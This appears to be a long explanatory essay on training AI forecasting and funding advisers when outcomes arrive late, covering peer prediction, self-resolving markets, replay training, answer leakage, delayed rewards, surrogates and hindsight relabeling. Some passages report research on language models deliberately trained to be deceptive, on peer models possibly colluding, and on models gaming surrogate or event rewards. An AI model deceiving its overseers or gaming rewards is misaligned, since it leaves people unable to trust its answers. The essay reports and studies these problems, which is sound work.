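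This is good evidence that people will try about as hard to predict a trustworthy panel as to predict the event. But the panel was apparently the same 17 superforecasters, who were competing to predict the real outcomes and so had no reason to settle on a low-effort answer. The experiment therefore did not test the main danger, which arises when two groups score only each other. Its forecasting horizon was also under four weeks, so the panel and the participants could draw on much the same news.

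In the second study, two groups did score each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both as things stood and under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government never adopted, just as the foundation can't observe what project B would have achieved. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

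The forecasters were much less accurate about how many people would die under existing policies. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Their policy ranking could still be right, because an error in the baseline may cancel out when comparing policies. Later research supported their view that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

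It's also hard to know how much the agreement means. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 column, points out that forecasters could match the research by finding the best paper and reporting its results. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### A market that settles itself

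*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that reduces the incentive to hide private information by letting later forecasters see earlier forecasts. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the forecasts so far, adds what she knows and states a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so no forecaster knows whether she is the last. The final forecast serves as the answer for scoring.

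A forecaster who moves the probability from p to q receives

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where r is the final forecast. This is the amount by which she reduced the *cross-entropy*, a measure of how badly one probability predicts outcomes drawn from another. Suppose she moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7. If the final forecast is 0.9 she earns 0.25, and if it is 0.3 she loses 0.26. If she leaves the market at 0.5 she earns nothing, whatever happens later. Lazy agreement is still an equilibrium, but it pays zero, so it is much less attractive than in reciprocal scoring.

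The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because she knows everything the earlier forecasters revealed, plus more. Take the forecaster whose document favours A, and let one more person read an independent document after seeing her report of 0.7. With probability 0.58 the second document also favours A, and the second reader's belief rises to 0.845. With probability 0.42 it favours B, the two cancel out, and the belief returns to 0.5. The average is

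0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70

The first forecaster expects the later forecast to equal her own belief on average, so she does best by reporting that belief, 0.7. When the other person couldn't see her report, her best answer was 0.53.

However, the payment formula rewards agreement more when both forecasts are extreme. If a forecaster and the final forecaster both say 0.7, she earns 0.08, but if both say 0.9, she earns 0.37. This gives her a reason to exaggerate, hoping that later forecasters will treat her report as strong evidence.

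Srinivasan and colleagues limit how much a forecaster can influence the final forecast. They pay the last k forecasters a flat fee, so anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least k people after her, each with new evidence that reduces the effect of her report. The paper gives an upper bound on how far a false report can shift her expectation of the final forecast. For documents that are right 70% of the time, the bound is 0.20 with ten later forecasters and 0.006 with fifty.

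Honesty can become the best strategy before the shift disappears, because later forecasters may ignore a report that no possible evidence would justify. If each document can only favour A or B, the paper's formula requires just six later forecasters. If evidence can vary in strength, small exaggerations are harder to detect, so more forecasters are needed.

The flat fee makes the market longer. With k = 50 and a 1% chance of closing after each report, an average of 100 forecasters take part, and each has about a 60% chance that her pay will depend on her forecast. Nobody knows in advance who will get the flat fee, so everyone still has some reason to be careful.

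The proof also needs strong assumptions. Forecasters must be perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and they must share a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Each piece of evidence must be informative but not decisive, and different pieces must always lead to different probabilities, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. The pieces of evidence must also be independent of each other once the true answer is given.

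This last assumption will often fail. Suppose five forecasters read the same article, which should move the market from 0.5 to 0.7. If everyone treats their reports as independent evidence, the market moves to 0.99. The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful on questions about value, such as how to weigh scientific knowledge against benefit to patients.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the market is a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what everyone else will choose. If a forecaster thinks the probability is 90% and everyone else thinks it is 10%, her bet moves the market to 90%, the next person moves it back, and she loses money. Another reader replied that repeating the consensus earns nothing. That is true, but the dissenter still does better to stay quiet unless later forecasters treat her report as evidence. The common-prior assumption guarantees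 that they will, though real people may not.

### Voters and language models

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their market. More recent evidence on related methods comes from a large betting site and from language models.

Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on how its questions should resolve. Voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners, so each voter has an incentive to match the majority. An early 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says this usually works but describes one failure. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a "yes", although an apparent agreement in February had fallen through. Polymarket recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch, and then changed its recommendation to match the vote. The final result was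 99% for "yes", which was wrong, as anyone could have confirmed from the news.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

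ln(probability with the answer) − ln(probability without it)

If the expert's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.92. The idea is that informative answers help to predict other answers, including other models' mistakes, so the expert doesn't need to know the truth. In theory, if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium that scores at least as well as any other. With different priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool is large and varied enough.

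Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when earlier training made it deceptive. This worked even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

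These results are encouraging for questions that people can't easily check but some models can already answer. The researchers could measure truthfulness because correct answers existed, so the experiments tested whether the method can draw out existing knowledge rather than anticipate facts that don't exist yet. The theory also doesn't cover collusion, and models that learned the same mistake from similar training data could help predict each other's answers without colluding.

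### Chains of yearly forecasts

Another approach still relies on the distant answer but divides the wait into shorter periods. Suppose people want to bet on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. *Mantic Monday 11/15* proposes a series of five-year markets, so that traders don't have to wait eighty years to get paid. Traders in the market that opens in 2095 bet on the actual answer, those in the market that opens in 2090 bet on what the 2095 market's price will be at the end of 2095, and so on back to the present.

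*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes something similar with yearly markets, which might be needed because long-term bets can earn so little. If a market in mid-2023 gives a 90% chance that nobody will discover faster-than-light travel by 2030, a trader who is sure that nobody will can earn only about 1.5% a year by betting on it.

Ordinary prediction markets already let traders profit from predicting later prices, because they can sell before the question resolves. A commenter on *higher order forecasts*, a post by Ozzie Gooen, argues that a chain of markets, each predicting the next one's price, therefore adds little when many people trade, since an expected price rise next week will raise the price now. The commenter also argues that a chain doesn't help when few people trade, because nobody has much reason to expect the next price to be accurate. *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests that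 chains could still help by increasing the reward for spotting small errors in the price. A trader who thinks the true chance is 52% when the market says 50% can expect to make only 4% in an ordinary market. She could make much more by betting that the next market's price will fall between 50% and 55%.

But magnified bets on a price also make it more profitable to manipulate that price. If traders have a lot of money in the expiring market and little in the next one, they can cheaply move the next market's price to win their bets in the expiring one. Readers of the column also proposed holding the bets in a stock index fund, so that traders' money grows while they wait. This would deal with the poor returns without a chain of markets.

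Arun's *Recursive forecasting* adapts the chain to AI systems that optimize only for near-term rewards. To forecast a November election, developers ask the model in August what it will say in September about its October forecast. In September they ask what it will forecast in October, and in October they ask who will win. They reward each answer according to the next one, and the last according to the election result. This resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method that trains each estimate on the one that follows it.

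Arun considers the final fact essential because without it the model could give any answer, as long as its later answers agreed. If the foundation asked every year whether A was the better project and the adviser always said 0.7, each answer would have zero error when scored against the next. The same would be true if the adviser always said 0.2.

Forecasts can drift even in a chain that ends in a fact. Suppose each year's forecaster reports 0.02 more than she expects next year's forecaster to say. After ten links, the first forecast is 0.20 too high. Yet each link's bias adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to its expected squared error, which is almost impossible to notice on a single question. Arun finds that under a logarithmic score, such a bias can grow exponentially rather than linearly. Training can correct the bias because every link produces a measurable error, but only with many similar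 chains.

### Facts that nobody has yet

Suppose the 2036 verdict will depend largely on whether project A's vaccine still protects people after five years. Forecasters today give this a 60% chance. They think the panel will prefer A with probability 0.9 if the protection lasts and 0.4 if it doesn't. Their best forecast of the verdict is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

At best, peer scoring can bring out this 0.7, even if the evidence is scattered among fifty people. That is valuable when the foundation is choosing between A and B, because nobody can know more at that point. But no payment rule can reveal in advance whether the protection will last, and so whether the panel will end up near 0.9 or 0.4. If forecasters can foresee a bias in the panel, the 0.7 will include that bias too.

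Peer scoring is a worse substitute when the foundation wants to find out whether its adviser predicts better than other forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Experts in the field gave higher figures, but none above 43.5%.

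An adviser that gave the first of these results a 60% chance would have had a penalty of 0.26 if scored by squared distance from the superforecasters' 9.3%, while a rival that said 10% would have had almost none. Scored against the actual result, the adviser's penalty would have been 0.16 and the rival's 0.81. A system trained to match the superforecasters would have learned to make the same mistake they did.

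Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* to supplement event-based scores with peer scores, including for things that events can't settle, such as how insightful an explanation is. The foundation could similarly pay forecasters every month for predicting each other's forecasts, while still sending ten of its 100 grants, chosen at random, to the panel in 2036. The prospect of those ten verdicts would give forecasters some reason to look beyond the current consensus, if they expect to still be there to collect the money.

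## How is a model trained on results that arrive weeks or years later?

A developer training the foundation's adviser needs thousands of results before the model becomes obsolete. The developer can use past results, wait for new ones, adjust for those that haven't arrived, or train on an early measurement instead of the final result.

### Replaying the past

In a replay, developers pick a past date, show the model only what had been published by then, and ask it what will happen next. They already know what happened, so they can calculate the reward immediately. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The 5,120 yes-or-no questions covered areas such as politics, economics and business. The forecast dates fell between July 2024 and January 2025, and the outcomes came days to several weeks later.

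The researchers generated each question solely from a collection of news articles frozen at the forecast date. A second language model then read later articles and recorded whether the event had happened. This second model never saw the forecasts, so the model in training could not influence it.

The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what happened, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. The model made four attempts at each question, and training raised the likelihood of attempts that scored above the average of the four. Suppose its forecasts for an event are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, which average −0.30, so training favours the reasoning that led to 0.8 and 0.9. This question alone would teach the model to be more confident. But when a similar event doesn't happen, the reward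 is −2.30 for a forecast of 0.9 and only −1.20 for a forecast of 0.7. If such events fail to happen three times in ten, forecasts near 0.7 get the highest average reward over many questions.

The researchers tested the trained model on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and on 500 more generated questions, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better).

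| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Before training, the model scored hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Only about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", according to Bosse and colleagues. If the 293 test questions were typical, a forecaster that always answered 0.3 would score 0.21, about the same as the larger model. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning that most things people ask about don't happen. The trained model probably learned more than that, since its score of 0.179 is better than 0.21.

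Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, write that one of the main difficulties of training on events is that a model can earn a good reward without reasoning well. They suggest adding sub-questions and extra rewards to make this harder.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had their model find its own evidence during training, whereas Turtel and colleagues chose what theirs would read. This meant the reward could also improve the model's searching. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was trained on 2,113 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. It could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, but it couldn't see the market price. The reward was 1 minus the Brier penalty. Giving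 no answer earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 for a forecast of 0.5.

After training, the model answered almost every question, up from 79%, and made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. Its *calibration error*, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is much more expensive, though newer models have since overtaken it.

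However, both scores are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 0.5. The researchers also assigned 0.25 to every question a model declined to answer, so a model that declined all 265 would have come first. The market price scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the market. The training made the model's probabilities better calibrated but didn't give it whatever information the traders had.

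The safeguards may be part of the reason. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the cutoff, and had another language model reject any page that seemed to reveal the answer. In one published transcript, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article about America's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and a page on American elections and Iran. The model then relied largely on old evidence about Trump's first term. Its forecast of 0.20 was reasonable, and no meeting took place, but a person forecasting that day could have read much more.

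### How answers leak

Filters like these are meant to prevent *leakage*, in which information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of leakage, including some that no page filter can catch.

The choice of test question can reveal the answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a 2021 question, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because they already know the answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have known by 2025 that the answer was "yes". A model that knows the test date can therefore deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. They recommend using only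 questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

A less obvious leak can come from how search engines rank pages. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returns articles about American politics, because the engine ranks old pages using later data about that date. Every page might have a correct date and mention nothing from the future, and so pass all three of Afifi and colleagues' filters. The selection of pages would still point towards the answer.

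The model's original training data may also include the outcome. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since people were already discussing the visit in October. Even so, a model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff. Afifi and colleagues used only questions from after their model's release. Turtel and colleagues relied on Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, though the model came out in April 2025, three months after the last forecast date in their training data.

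Training can itself create leakage. If a model learns who won an election and is then trained on a question about that party's primary, the election result gives it a strong hint. Sorting the questions by date removes the hint, but the model has then always been trained on events from just before each forecast, so it only learns to forecast a short way ahead. Turtel and colleagues' training questions span the American election of November 2024. A model that learned the winner from them could do better on many questions about 2025 without getting better at forecasting.

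Some recorded outcomes are also wrong. A human expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions in Bosse and colleagues' system and found four mistakes, including two questions that the system should have cancelled. Training on errors like these makes a model too cautious. If one label in twenty were reversed, events with a 99% chance of happening would be recorded as happening only 94% of the time (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05), and the model would score best by predicting 94%.

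For the foundation, the main limitation of replay is that the result has to be newer than the model's training data. This is manageable for events that resolve within weeks, but replaying a decision whose result takes ten years would require a model whose training data ended ten years ago. Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models recall poorly, and an obscure grant from 2016 might qualify. But people tend to write more about projects that succeed, so a model could reasonably predict that a vaccine failed because the training data never mentions it.

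Most of these problems disappear if the questions are still open when the model answers them. Metaculus runs live contests on such questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in summer 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. These contests rank complete systems, though, so they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from training on outcomes.

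### Waiting for the answer

Developers can also train on live questions by waiting for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026), by Han, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that does this daily. At 20:00 it collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt without a reward. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in each missing reward as the negative of the Brier penalty, and uses the completed attempts to update the model. This is called *reward backfilling*.

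The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day, and the gains carried over to multiple-choice and numerical questions that the models had not trained on. This is good evidence that delayed rewards can work, but weaker evidence that the models learned to analyse events. The researchers didn't block betting sites, so a model could have improved by getting better at finding the odds.

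The main technical cost of waiting is that the model's policy has changed by the time the reward arrives. On FutureWorld's timetable, there is normally one update between an attempt and its reward, so the change is small. For the foundation's adviser it could be large. Suppose that vaccine projects succeed half the time and diagnostic projects 30% of the time. The adviser once recommended vaccines in 80% of cases, but now does so in only 20%. Its old recommendations succeeded at a rate of

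0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46

This overstates how well the current policy would do. To correct for the change, developers can weight each old result by how much more or less likely the current policy is to make the same choice. Vaccine results get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and diagnostic results get 0.8/0.2 = 4:

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.34

Weighting each old attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it gives the right answer for the current policy. This correction becomes unreliable when an attempt has many steps, because the ratios for the steps multiply. If the current policy is 5% more likely to take each of 100 steps, the attempt gets a weight of about 131, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006. A few old attempts would then dominate training. Common algorithms avoid this by limiting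 how much the ratio can affect an update, but this also limits what the model can learn from actions it used to take and now rarely takes.

Once a new model has replaced the adviser, only a record of each proposal, recommendation and result remains. Developers could use these records to train the new model to predict results. By then, waiting for results amounts to replay and carries the same risk of leakage.

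Delay also means that the system keeps making decisions before it learns whether earlier ones were mistakes. Theorists measure the resulting loss as *regret*, the total reward a system loses compared with always making the best single choice. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay depends on whether each option's chance of success stays the same. If it does, delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret. With a ten-year wait, the foundation's adviser has about 1,000 results outstanding at any time. If a bad choice loses 0.1 successes on average, the delay adds around 100 lost successes at most, however long the foundation continues.

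If the best choice can change in any way at all, delay multiplies the regret instead. One way to see this is to imagine 1,001 separate advisers taking turns, so that each one has received its last result by the time its next turn comes. Without delay, a good learning method's regret over T decisions grows like √T. Each of the 1,001 advisers makes only T/1,001 decisions, so their total regret grows like

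1,001 × √(T/1,001) = √(1,001 × T)

This is about 32 times the amount without the delay. Research funding is probably between these two cases. Some signs of a good proposal last for decades, but a promising field can become a dead end within a few years.

### Results that are still missing

Over five days, FutureWorld could not find an outcome for 36% of its questions at the scheduled time, and it discarded those questions. Some events were late or cancelled, and some websites hadn't yet published the result. Discarding these questions biases the training data when one answer is more likely to be missing than the other, which is often the case. Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen, and that news sites quickly report 90% of the events that happen but only 50% of the non-events. The system will find 36 "yes" answers and 30 "no" answers, and a model trained on them will learn a rate of about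 55% instead of 40%.

Treating a missing result as a "no" can be just as misleading. Advertisers have long had this problem, because someone who clicks on an advert may not buy anything until days later. Suppose 1,000 people click on an advert and 100 of them will eventually buy the product, half of them within a day. After one day, counting everyone who hasn't bought it as a failure gives a sales rate of 5%, half the true figure. A new advert would therefore look worse than an equally good old one, and a system trained on these labels would keep choosing the old one. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) introduced a widely used solution.

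Chapelle's method estimates two things together: the probability p that a click ever leads to a sale, and how long sales take to arrive. If a fraction s of eventual sales take longer than the time that has passed, the probability of having seen no sale yet is

(1 − p) + p × s

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the probability of no purchase after a day is 0.95. Of that, 0.05 comes from people who will still buy, so someone who hasn't bought after a day has a 0.05/0.95 = 5.3% chance of buying later. The missing result counts as a small chance of success instead of a certain failure, and that chance shrinks as time passes. Statisticians call such results *censored*, because the observer knows only that the event has not happened so far.

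The same correction could help the foundation, whose failures will tend to arrive before its successes. Suppose it funds 100 vaccine projects, of which 40 fail within three years, 40 fail after year five, and 20 succeed in year ten. At the end of year five, only the first 40 projects have results, all failures. The success rate appears to be zero whether the foundation discards the other 60 or counts them as failures. An adviser trained on this record would learn never to recommend a vaccine project.

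To do better, the foundation needs to know how long successes usually take, and it can only learn this from projects that are old enough. Early on, a high success rate with long delays produces the same results as a low success rate with short ones. The foundation could use the delays from older vaccine programmes, but this assumes that vaccine development still takes as long as it used to. If AI speeds up the research, a project without a result after five years is less likely to succeed than the foundation would estimate from the old figures.

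### Training on an early measurement

The foundation could use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the final result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) presents a way to combine several surrogates. Researchers use older cases to learn how the early measurements predict the long-term outcome, then calculate this prediction, the surrogate index, for new cases whose outcome is still unknown. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

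Suppose the foundation's old records show that 40% of projects that enter a human trial within two years eventually benefit patients, compared with 10% of the others. Under the previous adviser, 30% of projects entered a trial in time. Under a new one, 50% do. The predicted rates of benefit are

previous adviser: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

new adviser: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The foundation can therefore estimate after two years, instead of ten, that the new adviser is better by six percentage points.

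The key assumption is that the decision affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. Once the foundation knows whether a project entered a trial, the project's prospects should not depend on which adviser picked it. The relationship between trials and benefits also has to be the same for new projects as for old ones.

A well-known example of a failed surrogate comes from medicine. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress these beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but also killed people in a way that measuring those beats didn't capture.

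Using a surrogate as a reward makes such a failure more likely. If training rewards the adviser for every project that enters a trial within two years, the adviser may learn to pick projects that rush into trials with weak candidates. If only 20% of its trial projects benefit patients, its true rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, worse than the previous adviser's 19%. The index would still be 25%, because it is based on old records, which were accurate but described projects that nobody had selected for reaching a trial quickly. The foundation can limit the damage by recalculating the index as ten-year results arrive, but by then the error will have affected years of funding.

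A more cautious approach is to label an early score as a forecast and keep a record of it. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes such a system for business plans. Language models extract facts and classify the steps in a plan, and fixed code turns these into a score. For example, the code multiplies a step's usual chance of success by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, depending on the evidence for and against. The scores are stored in a frozen file before anyone adds the outcomes, so nobody can adjust a forecast after learning the result. Developers could also use such a score as a provisional reward and revise it later.

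The evidence that the scores predict anything is thin. Manchuliantsau tested them on 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014, six of which had succeeded. A random success had a 0.756 chance of scoring higher than a random failure, where guessing would give 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.471 to 0.980. A language model that judged the companies directly got 0.678 on the same measure when their names were hidden and 0.761 when they were shown. With so few companies, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the model recognising some of the famous ones.

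### From events to verdicts

The foundation ultimately cares whether its projects were worth funding, but there are far fewer records of such judgments than of elections or temperatures. Citations are the closest substitute available in large numbers. Anyone can look up a citation count, but the count reflects many decisions by later researchers about which work deserved a mention. Several groups trained models on citations in 2026.

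Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received many more citations than the other. They gave a model both titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more-cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training, scored 81.6%.

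The improvement carried over to papers from 2025, after the training period, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also carried over to review scores, a different kind of judgment. Given two papers submitted to a machine learning conference, the model picked the one with higher scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. The model seems to have learned something that later readers and early reviewers both respond to, which could be quality but could also be a fashionable topic or a well-written abstract.

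An abstract often includes the results, which a funder deciding between proposals wouldn't have. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reduced computer science papers to a research goal and an idea, leaving out the findings, and trained a model to predict which of five levels of citations per year each paper had reached. It predicted the correct level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and roughly 20% for guessing. But the papers date from 2010 to 2024, so the underlying model may already have been trained on text about the most successful ideas.

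In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reviews whose ratings match later citations. It first learned to imitate human reviews of 16,861 machine learning papers. The researchers then rewarded it for giving each accepted paper a rating close to one-fifth of its citation count, capped at 10. For a paper with 30 citations, a rating of 6 earned 10 points and a rating of 8 earned 6.4. For a paper with more than 150 citations, a rating of at least 7 earned a bonus of 4 points.

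The test set was 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations. Among the 1,000 most-cited of these papers, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers, but nobody could have identified that group in advance. The model had already reached 0.681 on this group after training only on human reviews, so about two-thirds of its lead over the reviewers came before it was trained on citations. This is possibly because training on thousands of reviews averages out the quirks of individual reviewers.

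The reward also used raw citation counts, with no adjustment for age or field. A paper from 2018 has had much longer to collect citations than one from 2024, and a model can often guess a paper's age from the methods it uses. On 218 papers that first appeared after June 2024, where age matters less, the correlation was 0.651 for the model and 0.392 for the reviewers. This suggests that age doesn't explain all of the model's lead, although papers this recent have had little time to collect citations.

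Two of the groups then used their citation predictors as rewards for generating new ideas. Tong and colleagues had a model propose several follow-ups to a paper, and the predictor compared them in pairs. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. Ideas from a model trained with a predictor that had never learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain didn't depend on citations.

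In Kale and colleagues' experiment, the share of ideas judged to have high impact rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. Training the model only to imitate the ideas in real papers had lowered it to 26.6%. Neither group carried out the ideas. This is a serious gap because when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-generated ideas, the ideas lost the advantage they had held as proposals.

Even with a perfect predictor of citations, the foundation would learn only which work other scientists will use. Among Retrosight's grants, contributions to science were not associated with wider benefits, so an adviser trained on citations could be excellent at predicting scientific contributions but useless for predicting wider benefits. A panel could weigh both, but panel ratings are scarce. Retrosight's panel rated only 29 grants, while Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs to train on.

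## What does hindsight relabeling teach, and what does it leave out?

Hindsight relabeling doesn't need panel ratings, which are scarce, because a program can store a failed attempt as a success at whatever the attempt did achieve.

### Aiming for 7 and reaching 4

Suppose an agent moves along a line of numbered positions. It starts at 0 and tries to reach position 7, but runs out of time at position 4. It receives a reward of 0 for a move that ends at the goal and −1 for any other move. Every move in this attempt earns −1, so the rewards don't show which moves were useful.

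Hindsight Experience Replay, the method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores each move at least twice. The agent's last move was a step right from position 3, which goes into memory as

(position 3, goal 7, step right, reward −1, position 4)

(position 3, goal 4, step right, reward 0, position 4)

The second record describes the same move from the same place. Only the goal has changed, and with it the reward.

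The method needs a *goal-conditioned* policy, which takes both the situation and the goal as inputs. Without the goal as an input, the two records would contradict each other, because the same move from the same position would have rewards of both −1 and 0. The policy can learn how to reach 4, and after practice with many goals it can often reach ones it has never reached before, such as 7.

The training algorithm must also be able to learn from data that a different policy produced. The agent chose its moves while trying to reach 7, and a policy trying to reach 4 might have chosen others. The record is still useful because a step right from 3 leads to 4 whatever the agent is trying to do. Finally, a program must be able to determine which goal an attempt achieved, which is trivial for positions on a line but much harder for goals stated in words.

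### From 13 bits to 50

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which the agent changes a row of bits, one bit at a time, to match a random target pattern. The agent receives −1 for every move until the whole row matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never see a reward other than −1. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved the puzzle for up to 50.

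They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks, but with relabeling it learned all three almost perfectly. Rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to the target did not work, with or without relabeling. In some of these runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy contact usually moved the box the wrong way.

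The best results came from giving each move four or eight extra goals, taken from states reached later in the same attempt. With more than eight, performance fell because too few records still had their original goal. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly found that relabeling with a few well-chosen tasks worked better than relabeling with many random ones.

The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot. In simulation, it had been trained with the exact position of the box, but the real robot had to estimate that position from camera images. After the researchers added random errors to the positions in training, the policy succeeded in all five trials.

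### When luck looks like skill

Relabeling can mislead a learner when the same action doesn't always have the same result. Suppose the agent at position 4 can reach 7 in two ways. Walking takes three moves and always works. Jumping takes one move, but it lands on 7 only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent stuck at 5.

If the agent jumps 100 times, about ten jumps land on 7, and relabeling stores them as successes at reaching 7. It stores the other 90 or so as successes at reaching 5. If the memory holds only relabeled attempts, every stored jump with the goal 7 is a success, so jumping looks as reliable as walking and three times as fast.

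Keeping the original goals as well, as Andrychowicz and colleagues do, reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose all 100 jumps were aimed at 7, and the memory stores each jump once with its original goal and four times with the position where it ended. The ten jumps that reached 7 then add 40 relabeled successes to the 100 original records for that goal. Jumping appears to work in 50 of 140 records, or 36% of the time. If walking is worth only 0.3 of an immediate arrival because it takes longer, the learner will choose to jump, although jumping is really worth 0.1.

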